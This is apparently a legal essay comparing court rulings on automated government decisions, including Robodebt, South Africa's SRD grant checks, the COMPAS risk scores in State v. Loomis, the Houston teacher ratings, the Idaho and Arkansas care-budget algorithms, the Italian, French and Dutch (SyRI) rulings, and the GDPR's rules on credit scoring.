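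Outside warnings did not stop the scheme either. The welfare organisation ACOSS writes in *‘Shameful chapter’* that from December 2016 it urged the minister to suspend the scheme. Justice Beach held that by 2017 at the latest it was clear the debts had no proper legal basis, yet the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

The reopened class action accused five senior officials, including the head of the Department of Human Services and its chief lawyer, of misfeasance in public office. This requires proof that an official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of an act and the risk of harm. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the officials were liable. Holmes recommended that the authorities investigate some individuals for possible offences but did not publish their names. According to Now To Love, nobody responsible for the scheme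 has faced criminal charges. On Bovens's definition there was accountability, since the government had to explain itself and pay, but taxpayers bore the consequences.

### Australian reform

From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require government agencies and most larger businesses to disclose automated decision-making in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must state the kinds of information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they help people make.

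Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) notes that the duty covers rule-based software and decisions about government benefits, so it would have covered Robodebt. Even a spreadsheet with formulas may count, according to The Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). This breadth is sensible, since a law confined to artificial intelligence would not cover a program like Robodebt's, which divided annual income by 26.

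The duty to disclose is still weaker than a duty to explain. Centrelink could have complied by writing that it used tax records to help identify overpayments, without mentioning averaging, telling Amato how it had calculated her alleged debt or showing that a statute allowed the calculation. The disclosure might have alerted lawyers and journalists, but they already knew about the scheme by the end of 2016.

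There is still no broader law on automated government decisions. The Attorney-General's Department closed its public consultation in January 2025 and has given no date for a draft, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). In September 2026, MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which is still before the House of Representatives. It would require agencies to tell people when a decision is automated, explain its basis and guarantee a right to seek review. Amato would have benefited from all of these measures if the letter had reached her. But Robodebt recipients could already seek review, and the government kept averaging incomes after it lost reviews.

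Proposals from the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, address that problem more directly. Its November 2026 report, *Computer Says No*, recommends compulsory audits, a public register of systems and an independent body with power to investigate them. It also criticises a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the staff who carry out the assessments are not allowed to correct its results, so their presence does not amount to meaningful human involvement.

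### The South African grant

Australian officials averaged incomes without legal authority. In South Africa, the rules for the Social Relief of Distress grant expressly permitted automated checks, but a court struck down those rules. The grant began in May 2020 as pandemic relief and now pays R370 a month.

About 8 million people receive the grant. People had to apply online, and two automated checks decided whether they were poor enough. One searched government databases, such as the tax and unemployment insurance records, for signs of income. The other checked the applicant's bank account, and anyone whose deposits for the month came to more than R624 got nothing.

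In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa held both checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Like averaging, the bank check replaced the relevant figure with one that was easier to obtain. It counted every deposit as income, including a single gift or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Twala ruled that income meant money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. He noted that the grant agency had itself called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its reports.

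Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The government argued that applicants should keep their entries up to date. Twala called it absurd to place that duty on applicants, since the databases belonged to the government.

An applicant could appeal, but the regulations barred any evidence that had not accompanied the original application. An applicant could not have used an employer's letter like the one in the April case. The government conceded that the rule was too narrow, and Twala removed the bar by deleting the word "not" from the regulation. He also added words that let people apply at the agency's offices.

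Twala's finding that officials used the checks for the ulterior purpose of saving money is more open to dispute. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people qualified but budgeted for only 10.5 million, which supports the finding. The Treasury answered that such a large grant needs protection against fraud, and that without the bank check it would in effect go to everyone. Twala could have chosen the narrower remedy that the applicants proposed as an alternative, which would have suspended reliance on the bank check until the government corrected its faults.

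The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the government's argument that staff could never process 15 million people a month by hand. Counsel for the applicants replied that the databases might wrongly exclude up to 33% of applicants, and that the appeal body refused 99% of about a million appeals a month. The refusal rate alone does not prove that the refusals are wrong, because even a generous system could attract hopeless appeals. But an appeal body that consults the same databases will tend to repeat their errors.

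The judges asked whether people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The Treasury warned that the High Court's orders could cost up to R139 billion a year. The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and will not finalise the basic income policy meant to replace it until the court rules.

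## State v. Loomis and secret risk scores in American courts

A Wisconsin judge cited a risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis in 2013. Loomis could not check the score's formula for errors because the company behind the software treated it as a trade secret. The judge and the justices who later heard the appeal did not know the formula either. By contrast, anyone who learned that Centrelink had divided an annual income by 26 could see why the result might be wrong.

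Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Wisconsin law let the judge take the dismissed shooting charges into account. The judge did not believe Loomis's version and sent him to prison for six years.

### What the judge saw

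The score came from COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe (now equivant) designed it to help corrections staff place offenders and plan their treatment. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer of COMPAS says he did not design it for sentencing.

COMPAS takes information from the offender's criminal file and an interview, and compares it with data about other offenders. It then produces three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, for the risk of pretrial misconduct, of any new crime and of a violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three.

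Loomis's lawyers received the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions with his answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times and that he had returned to custody at least five times while on parole. Northpointe had published that scores depended largely on criminal history, but it would not disclose how much each answer counted or how the software turned the answers into a number. Loomis could therefore check some of the facts used to calculate his score, but if COMPAS used a weighted sum, he could not check any of the weights.

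The bars were attached to a presentence report, which corrections staff prepare for the judge. The report warned that risk scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized".

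### Loomis's objections and the court's answers

Loomis argued that the score violated due process because he could not verify its accuracy, because it replaced an individual judgement with one about a group, and because it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected all three arguments in July 2016.

On accuracy, Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a judge had violated due process by basing a death sentence partly on information that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had seen the score, could correct the listed answers and could argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong.

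The court also considered studies of how well COMPAS predicts reoffending. New York had found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 California study found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. In a 2010 follow-up, the general recidivism scale scored 0.70, the conventional threshold for acceptable accuracy, but the violence scale scored lower. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, so 0.70 means that a randomly chosen reoffender has a 70 per cent chance of receiving a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population.

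The justices accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people. Someone who is young, unemployed and was first arrested at an early age can score medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offence. The justices reasoned that a judge who weighs the score with the other factors in the case still sentences the defendant as an individual. The Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10 per cent of cases, and the justices expected judges to use their discretion in the same way.

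The court's ruling on the use of sex shows how little it knew about the software. Loomis thought the software might count being male as a risk factor, while the state said it ranked each man against other men. Because men reoffend more often on average, the first method would raise a man's score, and the second would lower it compared with ranking everyone together. The justices nevertheless held that the use of sex "promotes accuracy" and that Loomis had not proved that the sentencing judge relied on it.

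### What a judge can do with the warnings

The justices allowed COMPAS on conditions. A judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the community can safely supervise the offender. The judge must also explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits and five cautions:

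- The maker has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and determines scores.
- Scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The software compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
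- Corrections staff, not sentencing judges, are its intended users.

The duty to give independent reasons is the most useful of these conditions, because an appeal court can check whether the other reasons hold up. The cautions are harder to apply because they are the same in every file. A judge can learn from them that a score may be wrong, but not whether Loomis's was too high or by how much. A sensible judge could respond to several of them by ignoring the score, which would leave little reason to attach it.

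The rule against determinative use has a similar problem. If the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score, the score made no difference, and if the score tipped the decision towards prison, the judge broke the rule. The score can still help with matters closer to its original purpose, such as drug testing or how often someone reports to a probation officer. Loomis's judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the justices accepted this. It may well be true, since Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned the score. But nobody can test such a statement, and a judge who has already passed sentence has a reason to make it.

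Secrecy also makes it likely that judges will count the same facts twice. The judge treated the score as support for what Loomis's history already suggested, but the score was largely a summary of that history. Without the weights, the court could not tell how much new information the score added. The justices trusted judges to use their discretion to correct the tool, although the studies of probation officers that Huq cites suggest that overriding a score can make predictions worse. Researchers have since tested risk scores in trials with judges.

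Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding "a significant problem" and recalled that lawyers for both sides could answer few questions about how the software worked. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the majority refused it without explanation, although Abrahamson thought the court "needed all the help it could get". Northpointe would presumably have defended its product, but the justices could have asked it which of the two accounts of how COMPAS used sex was correct. The court ordered no disclosure, even under seal. In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents the ruling as an affirmation of the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

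### The dispute over race

The caution about minority offenders refers to an analysis that the news organisation ProPublica published in May 2016. It compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' later arrests. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

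Northpointe replied that a given score indicated about the same risk for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's data roughly support this. Among defendants with medium or high scores, police later arrested 63 per cent of those who were Black and 59 per cent of those who were white. Both sides had described the scores correctly but measured fairness differently.

An invented example shows why a score usually cannot satisfy both measures. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, the software flags 60 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group 500 people reoffend, so the software correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200, or 40 per cent of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second group 300 people reoffend, so it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 120, or 17 per cent of the 700 who do not reoffend. A flag is equally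 reliable in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more likely to be flagged in the first.

Researchers proved later in 2016 that this conflict arises whenever the groups reoffend at different rates and the prediction is imperfect. In the Broward data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were arrested again within two years. Arrest rates partly reflect where police patrol and whom they stop.

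Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and when the formula is secret, the vendor makes that choice. Judges cannot use the warning to make the choice themselves, because lowering a Black defendant's score in response to it would make the sentence depend on race, which due process forbids.

### The Houston teachers

A year after *Loomis*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas treated secrecy very differently in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district had rated teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The software divided each result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 were rated "well below" expectations, so −2.01 earned a worse rating than −1.99,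 though the difference was meaningless.

The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It never checked the scores and, like the teachers, had no access to the source code. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and an expert with far more access to the code could not reproduce them either. The district would not promptly correct a mistake in one score, because SAS would have to rerun the whole analysis and charge for it, and the rerun might change every other teacher's score.

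Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. They could question the laboratory's director, but the appeals court held that this was not enough. Smith thought the teachers had a stronger claim, since chemists agree on how to detect cocaine but researchers disagree about how to measure good teaching.

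The district objected that the teachers could not put SAS out of business by forcing it to publish its secrets. Smith agreed, but held that a public employer could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. The proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". He rejected the argument that the scores were too unreliable for a rational government to use, since governments may use "blunt tools". But he let the teachers go to trial because they had no way to verify that the software had calculated their scores correctly.

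The trial never took place. The teachers' union AFT reports that the district settled, agreeing to restrict its use of such scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

Smith mentioned *Loomis* in a footnote as a case in which the factor at issue did not determine the outcome. The Houston school district had also called its score just one factor, but its own policy listed low scores as a ground for ending a contract. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would freely ignore them. The warning in Loomis's presentence report, by contrast, discouraged giving his score that kind of weight. Sentencing judges also have wide discretion over what they consider, while a public school must have good cause to dismiss a permanent teacher.

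These differences explain why Houston teachers gained a stronger claim to check their scores than a Wisconsin defendant facing prison, but they justify that result less well. The Wisconsin court could have used the Houston remedy, because Loomis asked only for a new sentencing hearing without the score, which would have let Northpointe keep its formula secret.

### Care budgets in Idaho

Medicaid, the joint federal and state health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Software sets each person's yearly budget. When many of the budgets fell, lawyers asked how the state had calculated them. According to the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that brought the case, officials answered that this was a trade secret. A judge soon ordered the state to disclose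 the method.

The method turned out to be a spreadsheet that only added and subtracted. One woman's calculation began at $24,476.75. The spreadsheet subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

Disclosure also exposed the data behind those amounts. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found in March 2016 that the state had built the tool from only 733 of its 3,512 participant records. It had discarded others for faults such as missing information and mismatched identity numbers, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little. They knew they should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so.

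People could once ask a staff member to reconsider their budget, and 62 per cent of those reviews led to an increase. Reviewers with authority to change the result therefore often used it, although the figure does not measure the tool's overall error rate, because the people who asked probably had the worst budgets. The state then abolished these reviews. Under the new system, managers could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase nobody had defined, and hearing officers could not change a budget at all. Participants could not use their own scored assessment booklet as evidence because its publisher objected to copying.

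Judge Lynn Winmill held that the tool was unreliable and so deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. He ordered the state to produce plans to improve and test the tool, define "health and safety", find each participant a competent helper before confirming a cut, and allow the booklet at hearings. He suggested that a protective order could safeguard the publisher's interests, with participants seeing only the pages they needed. An explanation alone would have helped little because, according to one service coordinator, most of the people affected could not read the notice.

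### Attendant care in Arkansas

Arkansas nurses used to decide how many hours of home help a disabled or elderly person needed. In January 2016 the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, and almost half of the programme's beneficiaries lost hours, as the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). One group claimed an average cut of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

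That November a federal judge ordered the state to explain each reduction in plain terms, with specific references to the method and to the person's health. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, a state judge went further in May 2018 and barred the algorithm for everyone, because officials had not properly told the public what they were changing when they adopted it. The defect resembles Robodebt's lack of legislation, although Arkansas had at least made a rule.

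The state issued an emergency rule to keep using the algorithm, and the judge held the department in contempt. The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt order in 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. By then Arkansas had switched to a different tool, in which nurses ask questions and another algorithm sorts people into tiers. That tool cut care for new claimants. The department also wrongly stopped or reduced some people's care before their appeals, which it called a mistake, and the federal appeals court let three of those people sue officials personally. The state then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to improve its notices and appeals, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyers.

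### Rulings since 2023

Idaho settled its case after the 2016 ruling and promised a new tool. It chose the Supports Intensity Scale, which is owned by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. The association refused to let participants see the user's manual, although it sold the manual on its website, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho noted. In August 2023, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as quoted by the ACLU of Idaho. The court upheld her ruling in March 2024.

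The association then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again. In March 2025, Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt for missing the June 2022 deadline for the new tool and ordered it to pay for a year of monitoring by the participants' lawyers (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2025). He did not punish it for choosing a secret method, because nobody on the selection panel, which included those lawyers, had thought to ask about the manual. The participants had won access, but in September 2025, nine years after Winmill found the old tool arbitrary, officials were still selecting a replacement, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). An agency could avoid this by demanding disclosure before it signs a contract.

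Other claimants may not get as far as those in Arkansas. In August 2025 the federal appeals court that had let the Arkansas claimants sue dismissed a suit by Gillian Filyaw, a Nebraska woman who said the notice ending her Medicaid coverage violated due process. According to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*, the judges saw no ongoing violation, so the state's constitutional immunity blocked the case. Her case did not involve a secret model, but the same immunity could block a suit by someone whose notice gives only a score. Filyaw petitioned the US Supreme Court, pointing out that six other appeals courts would have let her sue. In the seven states the court covers, people in her position can still try the state courts, as the Arkansas claimants did in 2017.

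## Italian, French and Dutch rulings that the state must understand its algorithms

The Houston and Idaho judges asked whether the people affected could check a result. Between 2018 and 2020, courts in France, Italy and the Netherlands also asked whether the state could control and account for its software. An authority that could not risked losing the right to rely on the software, even if nobody had proved a mistake in a particular case.

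### Teachers sent to distant provinces

A 2015 Italian law began a mass hiring of state school teachers. The education ministry used software to assign them to posts and, in 2016, to decide who could transfer where. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, cites a press estimate of at least 10,000 affected teachers. Some teachers with autistic children had to move from Calabria, in the far south, to Prato in Tuscany.

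*Garanzie e limiti all'uso dei sistemi d'intelligenza artificiale nel procedimento amministrativo* (Tomassi, 2026) explains that the hiring ran in phases, with one filling ordinary vacancies across the country and the next filling additional posts. Some well-ranked teachers got jobs in the earlier phase, in distant provinces and at a school level where they had never taught. In the later phase, teachers ranked below them got permanent jobs in their chosen subject and home province. The higher-ranked teachers could not find out why they had fared worse.

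The regional administrative court in Rome objected to letting software decide at all, because in its view even perfect software could never replace an official's own assessment of a case. The ministry appealed in a dispute about the transfers, arguing that the algorithm merely put its rules into mathematical form.

In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, dismissed the appeal but took a more favorable view of software. The judges thought agencies should generally welcome automation in repetitive procedures, because it saves time and removes the risk of a careless or dishonest official. They also saw no reason to exclude it from decisions that involve discretion, although German law does so, according to Biber.

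They attached three principles, drawn largely from the GDPR. The first is that the algorithm must be knowable. People have a right to know that software is making a decision about them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The authority must also know who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, what it prioritizes and which data it uses. It must explain the technical formula as the legal rule it applies, so that a judge can compare that rule with the statute. Robodebt's officials would have struggled to give this explanation, because no legal rule supported dividing a year's income by 26.

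The Italian judges did not accept the supplier's wish for confidentiality as an excuse. They reasoned that a company that supplies tools for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. Loomis would probably have won on this point in Italy. Biber describes a similar result in Sweden, where the town of Trelleborg claimed that the code of its welfare software was a trade secret, but an appeal court ruled that it was a public document.

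The second principle is that the algorithm must not decide alone, so somebody in the process must be able to check, confirm or reject its result. The judges derived this from Article 22 of the GDPR and cited *Loomis* as a foreign example, presumably because the Wisconsin court had said that a score may not determine a sentence. The principle is hard to reconcile with their praise for procedures in which software leads directly to the final decision. No official could reconsider thousands of teacher transfers one by one, since moving one teacher changes which posts are left for the others. The principle and the praise are compatible if an official can check the rules beforehand and correct individual results afterwards, but the judgment does not specify how much checking is enough.

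The third principle forbids discrimination. The authority must correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. Even if an algorithm is knowable and a human reviews its decisions, it breaches this principle if it disadvantages people because of, for example, their ethnic origin or health.

The ministry lost on the first principle. In an April 2019 ruling, teachers had proved individual breaches of the law. This time the judges held that the procedure was invalid merely because it was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts. The ministry had assumed that whatever the software did was lawful, when it should have proved this by explaining the instructions and how they worked. An English criminal court would have started by presuming that the computer was working correctly.

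### The French bar on self-revising algorithms

In 2018 the French parliament amended the data protection act to let agencies base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, to strike down the change. They argued that officials would stop assessing individual situations, and that a self-learning algorithm could revise its own rules until the agency no longer knew which rules it had applied.

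The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the provision because of its limits. An agency may use an algorithm only to apply rules and criteria that it has defined in advance, and those rules need a basis in existing law. The Conseil therefore concluded that the agency does not hand over any power to make rules.

The decision letter must state that the agency used an algorithm, and anyone affected can ask for its main characteristics. If the agency cannot explain how the algorithm works without revealing certain protected secrets, such as national defence secrets, it may not decide by algorithm alone. This makes full automation depend on disclosure, which the Wisconsin court did not do.

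A person can also appeal to the agency, which must then reconsider its decision without relying solely on the algorithm. If the case goes to court, the judge can demand that the agency disclose the algorithm's characteristics. An agency may not make decisions by algorithm alone when this involves processing sensitive data, such as health data or data revealing ethnic origin. A French agency therefore could not let software alone set a disabled person's hours of care.

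The council also required the agency to have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person in detail and in an intelligible form how the algorithm handled their case. An agency therefore may not rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the agency's control and validation.

In France, unlike in Italy, the first decision can be entirely automatic, and a person reviews it only if somebody appeals. This suits a simple calculation such as a tax bill. It works less well for people who never open the letter announcing the decision, as happened with the Australian debts.

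These conditions also apply only when the algorithm decides alone. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) describes a challenge by the students' union UNEF to a law that limited access to the algorithms universities use to sort applications. The council upheld the restriction, partly because a committee had to assess the applicants' merits and could not rely on an algorithm alone. But it required each university to publish its criteria after the admissions round and to say how far it had used algorithms. Rejected applicants could still get details of their own cases, but outsiders received only this general account. An agency can therefore reduce what it must disclose to the public by adding a committee, even if the committee rarely disagrees with the software.

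### SyRI

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It had a legal basis from 2014 and could link 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance. An earlier project had compared water companies' consumption figures with the recorded living situations of people on social assistance, presumably because high water use could suggest that someone who claimed to live alone did not.

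The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI worked. A government foundation replaced names and addresses with codes, ran the linked records through a risk model, and decoded only those the model flagged. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then decided which of these deserved investigation, and the minister sent risk reports on them to the agencies involved. A report could not be the sole basis for a penalty, but it could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person it concerned.

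The model gave points for each indicator of fraud, with more points for less probable circumstances, and flagged anyone who reached a cut-off. Parliamentary papers mentioned a few possible indicators, such as renting several lock-up garages while registering several vehicles in a short time. The government did not disclose the actual indicators, the points or the cut-off, saying that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour.

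Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued, saying that SyRI used deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, to search data on whole neighbourhoods. The government replied that the system used a simple decision tree to compare existing records. The judges could not tell who was right, because the government had given them nothing they could verify. They accepted ministers' statements to parliament that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but found that the legislation would allow it.

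The judges then applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with it only if the law allows the interference and it is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The judges accepted that fraud was a pressing problem and that the state should use new technology against it. OpenGlobalRights found this part of the ruling disappointing, but that acceptance makes the result harder to dismiss as hostility to fraud control.

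The government lost because the court could not verify its safeguards. The state said the labour inspectorate had validated the model, but gave no evidence of how. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the model would link fraud to low income or a migration background. Without the indicators, they could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with this risk. The analysts' review did not help, because their selection method was also secret. In February 2020 the court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect.

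The government's argument for secrecy has some merit for indicators that people can fake. If fraudsters knew that water use mattered, some would leave a tap running. But that is a reason to withhold the model from the public, and it doesn't explain why the judges also received nothing they could verify. The judges objected to the lack of insight "without further legal safeguards to compensate", which left room for a compromise. An independent body that examined each project in advance might have been enough, but they noted that the legislation provided for none.

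The judgment came late for parents in the childcare benefits scandal. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded back a full year's allowance over a small error, leaving some with debts of tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it also used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications to check, and one of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff who checked the high-scoring applications did not learn why they had scored high. The software caused only part of the harm, because officials chose to reclaim whole allowances and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. A parliamentary committee called the treatment an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

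### Could a learned model pass?

The teachers' software followed rules that people had written, and the Dutch government said the same of SyRI. A learned model has no such rules. Hofmann (2021), in *An Introduction to Automated Decision Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation*, observes that software in public administration works in practice like administrative rule-making, so the law on rule-making is a good starting point for judging it. But an agency that adopts a learned model may not be able to state the rule it has made.

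The French rule against algorithms that revise themselves is the easiest test to meet. Suppose a model adds 5 points for a missed appointment and 3 for a gap in employment, and the agency refuses anyone who reaches 10. A claimant with one of each scores 8 and gets paid. If the model then retrains itself on new cases and raises the points for a gap to 6, the same claimant scores 11. The agency may not refuse her on this score alone unless it has checked and approved the new points. It can comply by freezing the model and testing each new version before use, which is good practice anyway.

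The French duty to explain is harder to meet. An official can explain two numbers to a claimant, but a neural network may have millions. Good test results are a reason to trust the network in general, but they do not explain how it handled her case. It is also unsettled whether rules count as "defined in advance" when an agency approves a trained model. The agency could argue that they do, but the senators would surely have answered that nobody can define a rule without being able to state it.

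The Italian requirement to translate the formula into a legal rule is even harder to meet. A counterfactual explanation might show the claimant that she would have been paid without the gap in employment, but a judge would still want to know which provision makes a gap a ground for refusal. A learned model could meet the requirement more easily if it estimated a fact that the statute already makes relevant, such as the market value of a house, and an official could check the estimate against other evidence.

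The Dutch ruling is the most open to learned models, because the court objected to what it could not verify. A government that gave judges the training data, the indicators and the error rates in each neighbourhood would have a much better case, even if nobody could fully explain an individual score. However, the court quoted the Dutch Council of State's advisory division, which thinks an authority cannot properly justify decisions based partly on a self-learning system that its users do not understand. The court did not say whether it would have struck down a model that was disclosed but hard to interpret.

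The Dutch ruling also covers more than the French one. SyRI only chose people to investigate, so the French conditions for decisions based solely on an algorithm would not have applied to it, but Article 8 did because linking the records already interfered with private life.

### Italian rulings since 2019

Italian judges have since had to decide what counts as artificial intelligence. In a 2021 dispute over a tender for pacemakers, the Consiglio di Stato distinguished a traditional algorithm, which applies fixed rules, from AI, which constantly works out new criteria for drawing inferences from data. The public-sector union CISL FP (2025) reproduces the passage. This definition of AI is too narrow, since many learned models stay fixed after training until engineers update them. French agencies may not rely solely on the kind of system it describes.

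The distinction matters less because the 2019 principles also cover learned models. Slides by ANCI Marche (2026), a regional association of municipalities, quote a 2025 ruling that applies them to everything from simple algorithms to machine learning. An authority cannot refuse a request for documents on the ground that its automated system is hard to understand. Another 2025 ruling concerned public contracts, where the procurement code prefers open-source algorithms and guarantees access to the source code. The reasons for an algorithmic decision must refer to the code and the mathematical model, and the person affected can ask to see both, along with the data. For a learned model, the code may show only how the training worked. The weights are in the model, so access to both matters, though few bidders could interpret a large model.

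At least one Italian court has been less wary of claims that algorithms are neutral. Tomassi describes a dispute over payments to a mountain farm. The paying agency first used a published formula based on altitude and slope, which gave €23,729.84 for 2018 and €19,709.67 for 2019. It later recalculated the payments with a new formula that it did not disclose. The regional court in Campania repeated that algorithms are acceptable and praised them as impartial because they lack the personal feelings that can sway an official. The 2019 judgment was more careful, noting that people choose the data and criteria and that these choices are anything but neutral.

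In 2026 the Consiglio di Stato heard a case about ordinary exam software that nobody could examine. AgID, the state agency that issues guidelines on AI to other public bodies, had recruited a manager through a written test taken on computer. A candidate complained that a poorly identified outside company had run the test and that nothing guaranteed anonymity or stopped anyone altering the answers. ANCI Marche's slides quote the court's order for an independent expert to inspect the source code. In December 2025 the expert reported that the code, the procedural specifications and the system logs were all missing, so he could neither confirm nor rule out a malfunction.

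The judges found that the missing code made it impossible to establish whether the exam had been properly run, or to review the candidate's claim effectively. If they had presumed that computers work, he would have had no evidence to rebut that presumption. The judges added that AgID should have outsourced only the practical tasks and kept the ability to supervise them.

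## SCHUFA, Dun and Bradstreet and the explanation of credit scores

The candidate in the AgID case challenged a public body, which has to justify its decisions. A company that turns a customer away usually owes her no reasons, because businesses are largely free to choose whom they deal with. In the European Union, the main exception is data protection law. If software alone turned her away, the GDPR lets her ask how it reached the result, and she can usually have a person look at her case. In two judgments, one about the German credit agency SCHUFA and one about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how much these rights help someone with a poor credit score.

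### What Article 22 restricts

A decision made by software alone falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if it has a legal effect, such as ending a benefit, or a similarly significant effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. Courts use the preamble's numbered recitals to interpret the law, but the recitals create no rights by themselves.

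There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The French law on administrative algorithms relies on the exception for national law.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must provide safeguards that, at a minimum, let the person give her side, contest the decision and get someone at the company to intervene. When a statute authorises the decision, that statute must lay down suitable safeguards, so these vary from country to country. Under all three exceptions, software may use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin only if the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

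Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so Dutch courts have had to decide whether Uber's staff influenced driver deactivations enough to take them outside the article.

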